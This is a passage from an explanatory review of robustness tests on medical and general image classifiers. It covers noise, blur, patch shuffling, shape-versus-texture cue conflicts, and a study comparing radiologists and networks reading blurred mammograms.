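Almost any large change to an image might confuse a network, whatever it removes, so the team compared each of the other three alterations with random noise of the same size. They measured size as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences between the original and altered images. For noise with standard deviation s on n pixels, this is about s√n, so they chose s to match the average size of each alteration. The AUCs for matched noise below are calculated from the AUC differences the team reports.

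| Alteration | Four-view AUC | With matched noise | Single-view AUC | With matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Low-pass filtering | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| High-pass filtering | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Patch shuffling | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

High-pass filtering reduced the classifiers' performance far more than noise of the same size did. The classifiers were not much better than chance when they had only fine detail to use. The coarse structure that the filter removes includes overall brightness, breast density and the body of any mass, so it is unclear from this result which of them mattered.

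Shuffling is more informative about global contrast because it moves pixels without changing their values, so the mean and spread of greys in the image stay the same. A classifier like detector A would have kept its full AUC. These two classifiers lost 0.23 and 0.21, so neither can have relied on global contrast alone. Global contrast may still account for some of the remaining AUC, as may lesions small enough to fit inside one square.

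Oleszkiewicz and colleagues call the single-view classifier significantly more robust to low-pass filtering than the four-view one, because it performed 0.10 better with filtering than with matched noise, while the four-view classifier performed 0.01 worse. Most of that contrast comes from the noise. Filtering lowered performance by similar amounts, 0.04 for the single-view classifier and 0.06 for the four-view one, but matched noise lowered it by 0.14 and 0.05. A classifier that is unusually sensitive to noise can therefore look robust to filtering when noise is the baseline.

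The team didn't test brightness, so their results appear only in the noise column of the outcomes table. They also report only AUCs, so readers can't tell how many women's diagnoses would have changed.

### Changed diagnoses in melanoma classifiers

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, counted the diagnoses that changed when they altered test photographs. They first trained networks to tell melanomas from ordinary moles and confirmed that the networks performed about as well as dermatologists on the usual measures. They then rotated and flipped the test photographs and changed their brightness and contrast.

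In a set of 101 lesions from a remote dermatology service, the predicted probability of melanoma crossed the cut-off for 16 (15.8%) in at least one altered version of the image. Across the test sets, this share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The median change in the predicted probability was only 0.014.

Small changes to an image can alter many diagnoses when scores lie close to the cut-off, which was 20.9% for the remote dermatology set. The share of lesions whose diagnosis changes also depends on how many altered versions of each image the testers try, because a lesion counts as changed if any version crosses the cut-off. If each version had an independent 2% chance of crossing, ten versions would change the diagnosis of 18% of lesions. Rates from studies that tried different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable.

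These figures combine all the alterations, so they don't show how sensitive the networks were to brightness. Rotation may have caused most of the crossings. Young and colleagues were surprised because they had used the same kinds of alteration in training. They suggest that a network can train on only a few of the infinitely many ways to transform an image. Averaging the networks' predictions over several altered copies of each test photograph didn't improve the AUC.

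They also compared photographs taken during the same visit. Of the 79 lesions photographed more than once, 24 (30%) received conflicting diagnoses. This rate was higher than for the software alterations, but the photographs could differ in angle and magnification, and some pairs may have included one taken with a dermatoscope and one without.

### Noise and exposure closer to real scanners

Adding the same amount of noise to every pixel is a crude imitation of a scanner. In CT, the noise arises in the raw measurements, before software turns them into a picture. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) simulates it there. If I₀ photons set out along a ray and the body's total attenuation on that path is p, the number that arrive and the attenuation that the scanner infers are

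N ~ Poisson(I₀e⁻ᵖ)

p̂ = −ln(max(N, 1) / I₀)

The first line gives a random photon count N whose average is I₀e⁻ᵖ, and the second converts it back into attenuation. The error in p̂ is roughly 1/√N. If 100,000 photons are sent along a ray, the error is about 0.01 when a tenth get through and about 0.1 when a thousandth do. Rays through dense parts of the body are therefore noisier, and reconstruction spreads this noise over many pixels as streaks and grain.

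*A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* describes adding noise to the raw data of 100 lung-screening scans to imitate 25% and 10% of the original dose. The researchers reconstructed each scan at the original and both reduced doses with a smooth, a medium and a sharp filter, which made nine versions of every scan. This method is still a simplification, according to *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics* (2026), because real low-dose scans also contain artefacts and uneven noise that the Poisson formula leaves out.

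Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, tested a detector of lung nodules, the small spots that may be early cancers. Simulated noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect the diameter it measured. The greater effect on small nodules is expected from the example with the detectors, since a small nodule has few pixels over which to average the noise. Simulating a different reconstruction filter changed the measured diameter but not the confidence. The detector rarely missed a nodule altogether at the strengths tested, so the study does not show that these changes cause missed cancers.

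Soliman also compared real pairs of scans, which the scanner's software had reconstructed from the same raw data, one with a soft filter and one with a sharp filter. Across 155 nodules, the measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, and eight nodules (5.2%) moved into a different size category, which can change the recommended follow-up. The detector's confidence did not differ significantly between the two filters.

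The simulated filter changed the diameter by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real filter did, but changed the fine texture only about an eighth as much. The real sharp filter also multiplied the high-frequency noise by about five without measurably reducing the detector's confidence, possibly because it sharpened the nodules too. Either way, the effect of noise on a detector depends on the noise's grain and on what else changes with it, which a single value of s doesn't capture.

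Another lung-screening study, *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, found partly similar results. Changing the reconstruction filter did not significantly affect how many of the most important nodules the software detected. It did affect the software's sensitivity for identifying scans that contained such a nodule, and how the software classified the nodule's type.

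A noise test, like a brightness test, can be uninformative. Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated chest X-rays at half and a quarter of the usual dose. They based the noise on exposures of a phantom, a dummy made of tissue-like material, and tested networks for seven conditions at two image sizes. The AUC hardly changed. The paper gives the largest change as 0.014, although its table shows a drop of 0.017 for pneumonia (from 0.777 to 0.760). For lung lesions, the label closest to cancer, the AUC at a quarter of the dose was slightly higher than at the usual dose for one image size (0.748 against 0.734) and almost identical for the other.

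The likely reason is that the networks worked on images of at most 254 by 305 pixels. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging blocks of k by k pixels divides independent noise by k. The measurements that Erenstein and colleagues report imply that shrinking to 254 by 305 pixels reduced the noise of the quarter-dose images to about a seventh. They give the same explanation, but also conclude that lower doses may be feasible when a network reads the image. That conclusion would apply at most to networks that shrink their images this much, and shrinking can also erase a small lesion.

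Exposing a phantom repeatedly avoids simulation. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, placed a breast phantom with a highly suspicious mass in a mammography machine. They varied the voltage, the amount of radiation and the metals that shape the beam, and made five exposures at every combination. Transpara, a commercial cancer detector, scored the mass on a scale from 1 to 100.

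At the lowest exposures, the images were noisy and the scores were low. At higher exposures, the scores levelled off for most beams. Unexpectedly, the scores varied even when the exposure was repeated with nothing changed. At the machine's automatic settings, the five scores ranged from 33 to 56, with a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 9. At about half that exposure, the mean was 51 and the standard deviation was 12. With five images at each exposure, the standard error of the difference is nearly 7, so the 9-point rise could easily be due to chance.

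Paired comparisons of real exposures therefore need a baseline of repeated scans. A ten-point change in score after a change of settings means little if two identical exposures often differ by that much. Tests on stored images don't show this variation, because a fixed classifier always gives the same file the same score. The experiment used one phantom, one machine and one product, which normally combines four views of a patient. Alström and colleagues can't say whether the software or the set-up caused the spread in scores.

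Real exposure changes also rarely reach a classifier in the form ax + b. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* points out that companies mostly design their software for mammograms that the machine has already processed for display. Some of that processing adapts to the image's content, so a darker exposure may come out at nearly normal brightness but with more grain. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* describes a plan to image the same samples of human breast tissue at several settings, which would capture this processing on more realistic anatomy than a phantom's.

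### Retraining as a control

If adding noise to the test images lowers a classifier's AUC, the noise may have destroyed information about the disease, or the images may simply look unlike anything in the training data. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by adding the same kind of noise to the training images, training a new network on them, and testing it on noisy images. The new network has been trained on this kind of noise, so any remaining loss in AUC reflects missing information.

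If a network has an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary scans and 0.70 on noisy ones, and a network trained on noisy scans has an AUC of 0.86 on noisy ones, then lost information accounts for about 0.04 of the drop and distribution shift for the other 0.16. The 0.04 may be too high, since a better-trained network might recover more. The lost information may also be unrelated to the tumour. If noise hides scanner grain that happened to predict the diagnosis, the AUC stays lower even after retraining because the network can no longer use that shortcut. Testing on images in which the scanner doesn't predict the diagnosis would avoid mistaking the loss of the shortcut for a loss of information about the tumour. As with the networks trained on masked images, the second network's score is little evidence of what the original network used.

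Oleszkiewicz and colleagues retrained the single-view mammogram classifier on low-pass filtered images. Its performance still fell as the filter became stronger, so the fine detail must have contained something useful. They suggest it was microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks and can be an early sign of cancer. The specks fade in filtered examples, sometimes after only mild blurring. If so, a classifier ought to be sensitive to blur, and the team proposes a direct comparison with radiologists as the next step. But scanner grain is also fine detail, and the training and test images came from the same collection, so the classifier could have partly relied on grain as a shortcut.

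They did not retrain on noisy, high-pass-filtered or shuffled images, so their results don't show how much of the drop from 0.83 to 0.69 under noise came from the noise hiding lesions and how much from the images being unlike the training data.

*Deep learning models to predict mammographic density* reports that three kinds of network estimated breast density about as well from simulated low-dose mammograms as from standard ones, whether the researchers trained them on both kinds together or on each separately. Density is an average over a large area, like the mean that detector A uses, so it should withstand noise. The result doesn't apply to microcalcifications.

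Ghosal and colleagues trained new networks on noisy brain scans, which reached an average precision of 0.861 across the five noise strengths. Comparing them with the older classifier does not isolate the effect of training on noise, because that classifier's training images are unknown. The test set also had only ten patients. Ghosal and colleagues also used a separate network to remove noise from the slices before giving them to the older classifier. Its average precision then ranged from 0.509 to 0.797, lower than without noise removal at three of the five strengths, and it no longer detected any stroke damage at the cut-off of 0.5. Training a noise remover and a classifier together gave an average precision of 0.840, not significantly different from training on the noisy slices directly.

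## Tests that alter shape, texture or colour separately

A test of whether a classifier relies on lesion shape has to change the shape, keep everything else as constant as possible, and check whether the classifier's score changes. Changing the noise or brightness of a scan leaves the lesion's outline in place, so neither test can show whether the classifier uses that outline. Every available method of changing the shape also changes something else in the image, so each one needs a control for its side effects.

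### How to alter one property at a time

The simplest shape test uses silhouettes. The tester traces the lesion, fills the inside with one shade of grey and fills the rest with another. If the classifier still ranks cancers above benign lesions, it must be able to use the lesion's outline, size or position, all of which a silhouette keeps. A low score is weaker evidence that it cannot use them, because it was not trained on silhouettes. Tracing also turns a blurred margin into a sharp line, which removes a possible sign of cancer.

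Deformation keeps the lesion's own grey values. Software shifts the pixels near the margin by a smooth displacement u that fades to zero farther away. The new image takes its value at each point p from a nearby point in the old one:

x′(p) = x(p + u(p))

Suppose a round lesion has a radius of 20 pixels, and the tester makes the radius vary between 16 and 24 in eight waves around the edge. This lengthens the outline by 48% but increases the area by only 2%. A classifier that relies on an irregular outline as a sign of cancer should score the wavy version higher. The warp also stretches the texture near the margin, and resampling smooths the scanner's grain, so the tester can apply an equally strong warp that turns the circle into a smooth oval as a control.

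Patch shuffling, which the New York University team used on mammograms, cuts an image into squares and rearranges them. This keeps the patterns inside each square and breaks up larger shapes. But the cuts create false straight edges, and a small lesion may stay intact within one square. Patch rotation turns each square in place, so everything stays roughly where it was but edges no longer join up across squares.

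To remove texture and keep edges, testers often use a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weight of a neighbour at distance d whose grey value differs by g is

w = exp(−d²/2σ_d²) × exp(−g²/2σ_g²)

The second factor gives little weight to pixels on the far side of a strong edge, so the edge stays sharp. Faint edges blur much more.

Colour is the easiest property to remove, by converting the picture to greyscale or swapping its red, green and blue channels. In a skin photograph, this removes both the lesion's colour and any colour cast from the camera, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of the two the network used.

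### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Another method gives one object's outline the texture of another and records which of the two objects the network classifies the image as. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to test researchers' long-held assumption that convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs.

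The team first tried silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised these much better than the networks did, but the networks might have done worse only because they had never seen drawings. The team therefore made "cue-conflict" images, which look more like photographs. They started with 160 pictures of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only those that all four networks classified correctly.

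Software then adjusted the pixels of a new image until its features in a neural network matched two targets. The features at each position had to resemble those of the object picture, such as a cat. The correlations between features, summed over all positions, had to match those of the texture picture, such as elephant skin. Summing discards the positions of the features, so the second target contains texture but, in principle, no outline.

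Ten people and the four networks classified 1,280 such images. The standard measure counts only answers that match one of the two sources:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Retraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came from the training images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) still uses the measure.

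The retrained network also performed better than the ordinary one with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, but worse with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this was because it relied on sharp edges. Sensitivity to blur is poor evidence that a network relies on texture, since a network can also need fine detail to detect an outline.

In a control experiment, the team cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using the feature-matching software, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

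### The 2025 challenge

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the borrowed textures carried colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants also answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

In their own test, twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories, either unaltered or with one cue suppressed. The team cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, using 9 squares to disrupt global shape and 36 to disrupt local shape. The team also smoothed texture with a bilateral filter and removed colour by converting to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

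| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
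| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The 28% figure depends partly on their scoring rule, which accepted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the figure to 36%.

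The alterations also differ in strength, which is a larger difficulty. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

Shuffling also adds straight lines, so the team tested their effect by drawing them onto unshuffled photographs. With a grid of 64 squares, the lines alone cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% with basic training and 55% with modern training, while full shuffling cut it to 7% and 34%. The lines hurt both versions about equally, so they don't explain why modern training helps, but they could account for about half of the basic version's total loss and two thirds of the modern version's. The lines barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91% accuracy, but full shuffling cut it to 35%, about the same as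 the modern ResNet-50.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for differences in the strength of the alterations. They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and a grid-like warp to suppress shape, matching the two so that they made the categories about equally hard to separate. On similar photographs, this reversed the ranking, with networks relying more on texture than on shape. The matching may not be the only reason, because Burgert and colleagues used different alterations. Blur also removes sharp edges, which may have made texture look more important than it is.

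Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape-bias ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The ratio also depends on which labels a network can choose from. When CNNs could use any of their labels on the cue-conflict images, they named the shape in an average of 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. When the same networks had to choose from a short list, the averages were 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%. People also disagreed with one another about many of the textures.

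Kim and colleagues therefore made separate sets of shape images and texture images, from categories that people recognise mainly by one or the other. They score each cue by the rank r that the network gives the correct label, averaged over N images:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r

A correct label scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second place and 0.01 in hundredth place. ResNet-50 used shape and texture about equally, with texture making up 0.49 of its total sensitivity, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' claim that the network has no strong texture bias. But the score measures how well a network can use one cue alone, and the network may weigh the cues differently when both are present.

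The same kind of network thus looks texture-biased, shape-reliant or balanced depending on the test. Calling a classifier "80% shape-based" means little without saying how this was measured. Comparing two networks on the same test, as with the two versions of ResNet-50, is safer.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, training a ResNet-50 for each dataset. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results so that guessing scores 0 and accuracy on unaltered images scores 1:

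relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

If accuracy on a two-class task falls from 0.80 to 0.65, for example, half of the advantage over guessing remains.

Disrupting shape reduced performance most on everyday photographs. Satellite classifiers depended more on texture, which makes sense for images of fields and housing estates. Medical classifiers depended more on colour than the others, and generally less on shape than classifiers of everyday photographs. The paper presents these comparisons as curves rather than tables.

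The medical average combines five datasets with very different results. They come from the MedMNIST collection and contain microscope images of tissue and of blood cells, photographs of the retina, images of skin lesions, and chest X-rays. Smoothing the texture moderately harmed classification of tissue and blood cells but had little effect on the retina and skin sets. Chest X-rays are already grey, so removing colour could not affect them. None of the sets contains mammograms, breast ultrasound or CT scans of lung nodules, so the finding about colour doesn't apply to those.

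Even for skin lesions, the result is hard to interpret. The network classified 79% of the images correctly, but its average accuracy across the diagnoses was only 54%, so it did much worse on the rarer ones. The drop in accuracy also depended on the type of alteration. The network lost less accuracy from patch rotation than from shuffling, and more from swapping the colour channels than from removing colour.

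Burgert and colleagues also cite Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), who studied skin-lesion classifiers and warned that making medical networks rely more on shape may be counterproductive because the useful cues are entangled.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and lets the features of each patch depend on all the other patches. In principle this makes it easier to relate distant parts of an outline, but the advantage in the suppression results was modest. The plain ViT was about as robust to local shuffling as ResNet-50 with modern training, although the ViT has more than three times as many weights. Training made a larger difference than architecture in this comparison.

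Kim and colleagues found that two other types of transformer, Swin and a design that first combines information from neighbouring areas, were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT.

Transformers may be more vulnerable than CNNs to some shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to small everyday images, in a different place for each class. When they removed the square from the test images, the transformer lost the most accuracy and the CNN the least. Transformers usually receive the position of every patch as part of their input, which may have made this shortcut easier to learn. Scanner noise has no particular position, so the ranking might differ for it.

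The medical evidence is more limited. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a ViT with ResNet-50 on breast ultrasound images. It found that the most relevant region for the ViT could lie outside the lesion, while ResNet-50's tended to overlap it. The study measured relevance for the ViT by how closely each patch's features resembled those used for the diagnosis, without altering the image. A region outside the traced lesion can also be informative, since a tumour's acoustic shadow falls behind it. A network that relies on the lesion area may still use its brightness instead of its outline.

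### Few tests on real lesions

It is hard to find published studies that deform the outline of a breast, lung or skin lesion while keeping its grey values unchanged. Recent work has mostly compared classifier scores between lesions of different shapes, or trained networks to classify lesion shape.

*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) groups a cancer detector's scores by the radiologist's description of each mass. Among exams without cancer, the median score for round and oval masses was below the model's threshold of 0.1. One would expect this from a model that uses shape, but round and irregular masses also differ in size, density and surroundings.

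Labels can also depend on lesion shape. In *Ultrasound-based detection and malignancy prediction of breast lesions eligible for biopsy* (2025), 519 of 573 irregular breast lesions (91%) were candidates for biopsy, compared with 54 of 298 oval ones (18%). A rule based only on the word "irregular" would predict candidates with an AUC of about 0.85. But doctors consider shape when deciding whom to biopsy, so a model could reproduce their decisions without being equally good at finding cancer.

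*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) trains a network to predict the malignancy of lung nodules along with two features of their outline, spiculation (lines radiating from the edge) and lobulation (rounded bulges). The malignancy labels are radiologists' ratings rather than biopsy results, so the outline probably influenced the labels.

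*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a model that estimates eight named features of a nodule and predicts malignancy from them. Changing the spiculation value by hand can show how much weight the final step gives it, but only altering the scan can test whether the network estimated that value from the nodule's outline or from something that tends to accompany it.

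The nearest example of such an alteration is *Auditing Sybil* (2026), which studies a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. The study uses an image generator to remove nodules and insert others. Two radiologists checked the realism of the removals by judging 40 small volumes, half of them edited. They were right 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, but with so few volumes, they might still have had some ability to spot the edits. Inserting or removing a whole nodule tests whether the model responds to the nodule, but not which of the nodule's properties it responds to. The same approach could compare the model's responses to a smooth nodule and a spiculated one in the same place.

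Older evidence from skin lesions is mixed. Bissoto and colleagues found that networks did worse when a mask hid the lesion's outline as well as its interior. But Trivedi, Muppalla and Pathak (*Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, 2020) found that networks trained with shape-preserving masks did no better than networks trained on images without clinically meaningful information. Both results come from networks trained on masked images, so neither shows how much a classifier trained on unmasked images relies on shape.

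### Masses and microcalcifications

The useful signs depend on the lesion, so more reliance on shape is not always better. Radiologists judge a breast mass partly by its shape and margin, as *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) explains, so a classifier of masses that ignored deformation of the outline would miss important evidence.

Microcalcifications have no single large outline, so radiologists look at the form of the individual specks and how they are arranged, for instance in a tight cluster or along a line. Burgert and colleagues count fine local variation as texture. Under that definition, the specks would be part of the texture, and smoothing it away would remove signs of the disease. Shuffling would leave many individual specks intact but break up their arrangement.

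How well the filter preserves edges depends on the lesion. Burgert and colleagues set σ_g to 170 on a scale that ends at 255. If the grey values on either side of a faint margin differ by 30, the second factor in the filter's formula is 0.98, or 0.87 if the program sums the difference over three colour channels. The filter therefore averages across the margin almost as much as ordinary blur does, so a test designed to preserve outlines such as a dog's could erase the outline of a faint mass.

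Image size raises a similar problem. With 0.07 mm detector pixels, a 0.3 mm speck is about four pixels wide and a 20 mm mass is about 286. Shrinking the image to an eighth of its width leaves the mass about 36 pixels wide and the speck about half a pixel. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) trained one classifier on masses and another on calcifications to tell benign from malignant lesions, using crops resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The AUC was 0.802 for masses and 0.674 for calcifications. Lost detail may explain part of the gap, but calcifications may also be harder to classify at full size. Retraining both classifiers on larger crops would help separate the two explanations.

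## Radiologists and networks reading the same blurred mammograms

Altering an image shows what a classifier is sensitive to, but not whether a physician would react the same way. The 2020 robustness study of mammogram classifiers proposed comparing them directly with radiologists, and largely the same group at New York University (NYU) did so. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave ten radiologists and five networks the same mammograms at the same levels of blur.

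### The exams, the blur and the readers

The team used 720 screening exams, or 1,440 breasts. Of these, 62 had cancer, 356 had benign findings, and 1,022 had never needed a biopsy. Software left some exams sharp and blurred the rest at one of eight strengths. The filter keeps this share of a pattern that repeats every w millimetres:

share kept = exp(−λ² / 2w²)

Here λ is the strength of the blur, which ranged from 0.17 to 4 mm. When λ is 4 mm, the filter keeps 88% of a pattern that repeats every 8 mm, 61% of one that repeats every 4 mm, 14% of one that repeats every 2 mm, and almost nothing of one that repeats every 1 mm. The filter does not change the average brightness of the image.

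Blurring removes more contrast from small lesions than from large ones. Blurring at strength λ is the same as replacing each point with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of λ/2π, which is 0.64 mm at the strongest level. At that level, the centre of a round speck 0.3 mm across keeps about 3% of its contrast, and the centre of a straight line 0.3 mm wide keeps about 19%. A 20 mm mass keeps practically all of its contrast at the centre, and its edge softens but stays in place.

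Each radiologist read every exam once, at a blur level chosen at random for that radiologist and exam, and judged whether each breast had cancer. If a radiologist had seen an exam at several levels, remembering one reading could have influenced the next. The networks had no memory of earlier readings, so each of the five read every exam at all nine levels. They had the same design but different random starting weights. The main results come from the single-view classifier of the 2020 study, and the four-view classifier led to the same conclusions.

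### A model to fill in the missing readings

A radiologist's readings therefore fill only a ninth of the grid of exams and blur levels, about 80 exams per level. If one level happened to get the harder exams, a simple comparison of detection rates would blame the blur. Makino and colleagues dealt with this by modelling the probability that reader r calls breast n malignant at blur level s:

P(malignant) = σ(b_g + μ_n + γ_s,g + ν_r,g)

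The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The four terms inside it stand for

- b_g, how readily readers call lesions of group g malignant
- μ_n, how suspicious this particular breast looks
- γ_s,g, the effect of blur level s on lesions of group g
- ν_r,g, how readily this particular reader calls such lesions malignant.

Suppose the other three terms add up to 1 for some breast and reader. The probability of a positive reading is then 0.73 if blur has no effect, 0.50 if γ is −1, and 0.27 if γ is −2.

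The comparison covers two groups of lesions, microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions. The soft tissue group combines masses, asymmetries (dense areas in one breast that don't qualify as masses) and architectural distortions, where the tissue looks pulled in and thin straight lines often radiate from one place. The model also has groups for breasts with both types of lesion, lesions that don't show on a mammogram, and breasts without a biopsy.

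Makino and colleagues report two measures, confidence and separation. Confidence is the estimate of γ, which measures whether blur makes readers less likely to call a lesion malignant, whether or not it is. Separation is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of readings for cancers and for other breasts. For yes-or-no readings, it equals the share of cancers flagged minus the share of other breasts flagged, so a reader who flags 80% of cancers and 15% of the rest has a separation of 0.65. To treat radiologists and networks alike, the team calculated separation for both from readings that the fitted model generated.

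Used this way, the model may not detect a loss of accuracy, because γ is the same for cancers and benign lesions within a group. If blur made malignant masses look less suspicious and benign ones more suspicious, the two changes would tend to cancel out in γ. The networks' complete readings could reveal such a pattern directly, and much better than the radiologists' readings could.

### Results by lesion type

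The paper shows the results as curves, and the main pattern is as follows.

| | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Confidence and separation fall | Confidence and separation fall | Both still fall, slightly less |
| Soft tissue lesions | Almost no change | Confidence and separation fall | Confidence falls less, separation hardly changes |

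For microcalcifications, the radiologists' separation declined steadily at the milder blur levels and then levelled off, while the networks' held at first and declined at the stronger levels. One would expect a plateau once the specks have disappeared, since more blur cannot obscure them further. The networks' continuing decline may come from the missing specks or from the growing difference between the test images and the sharp training images.

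For soft tissue lesions, Makino and colleagues conclude that people and networks use different features, because blur affected only the networks. They also argue that the radiologists could see the blur. An earlier study had found that simulated breast movement becomes visible at 0.4 mm, and only three of the eight blur levels were below 0.4 mm. But a filter strength of 0.4 mm produces less blur than 0.4 mm of movement. Steady movement over 0.4 mm spreads a point with a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm, and the filter needs a strength of about 0.7 mm to match that. The blur therefore probably became visible at a higher level than the paper suggests, though the strongest levels were far above that threshold.

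A more serious limit is that the comparison rests on only 30 malignant soft tissue cases. (The exams contained 37 malignant soft tissue findings. The difference probably comes from breasts that had more than one finding or also had microcalcifications.) Ten radiologists gave about 300 readings of these cases, or roughly 33 per blur level. If they detected three quarters of the cancers, two levels would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The statistical model can detect somewhat smaller differences, because it also uses the benign lesions and accounts for some cases being harder than others. Even so, "almost no change" is compatible with a moderate loss.

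### What retraining changed

The team used the control described with the noise tests, training new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. For microcalcifications, most of the effect of blur remained, so the blur had destroyed information that the networks needed. For soft tissue lesions, the retrained networks separated breasts with cancer from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. Makino and colleagues attribute the original drop in performance mainly to the difference between training and test images, and conclude that fine detail is largely unnecessary for these lesions.

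This result weakens the claim about different features. A network trained only on sharp images may fail on blurred ones because its filters respond differently to soft edges everywhere, even if it recognises a cancer mainly by coarse structure. The radiologists may have had an advantage, since real mammograms are sometimes blurred when patients move. Makino and colleagues acknowledge that retraining radiologists on blurred images is impractical, and that it is arguable which networks make the fairer comparison. For soft tissue lesions, their conclusions depend to some extent on that choice, since neither the radiologists nor the retrained networks lost much separation, although they write that their main conclusions don't depend on it.

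### How pooling the lesions hid the difference

When the team analysed both lesion types as one group, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the cancers are microcalcifications, and a certain blur has these effects on the share of cancers detected:

| | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions | All cancers |
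|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | −30 points | 0 | −15 points |
| Networks | −15 points | −15 points | −15 points |

The pooled figures are identical for radiologists and networks, although the two differ on both types of lesion. Makino and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found in subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. In the textbook version, the relationship has the same direction in every subgroup. Here, two opposite differences cancel out, which is less paradoxical but equally misleading. The pooled result therefore depends on the mix of lesions. If the test set had more microcalcifications, the radiologists would look more sensitive to blur than the networks.

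The 2020 robustness study reported AUCs for all cancers together, so its results for blur may hide similar differences.

### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious regions

A second experiment tested which parts of the image contained the fine detail the networks used. Seven radiologists read 120 of the exams without blur, including all those with cancer. If they judged a breast malignant, they marked the most suspicious places on each view with up to three boxes, each roughly 250 by 250 pixels. The team then blurred the inside of the boxes, everything outside them, or the whole image, and ran the networks trained on sharp images on each version. It did this separately for each radiologist's boxes and averaged the results.

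For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes did about as much harm as mild blur everywhere, so at that scale the networks relied mainly on the regions the radiologists had chosen. As the blur got stronger, the harm from blurring the inside stopped growing, but blurring the outside continued to reduce separation. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the inside had a limited effect, and blurring the outside was about as harmful as blurring everything. Makino and colleagues suggest that the fine detail the networks use for these lesions may be scattered across the image.

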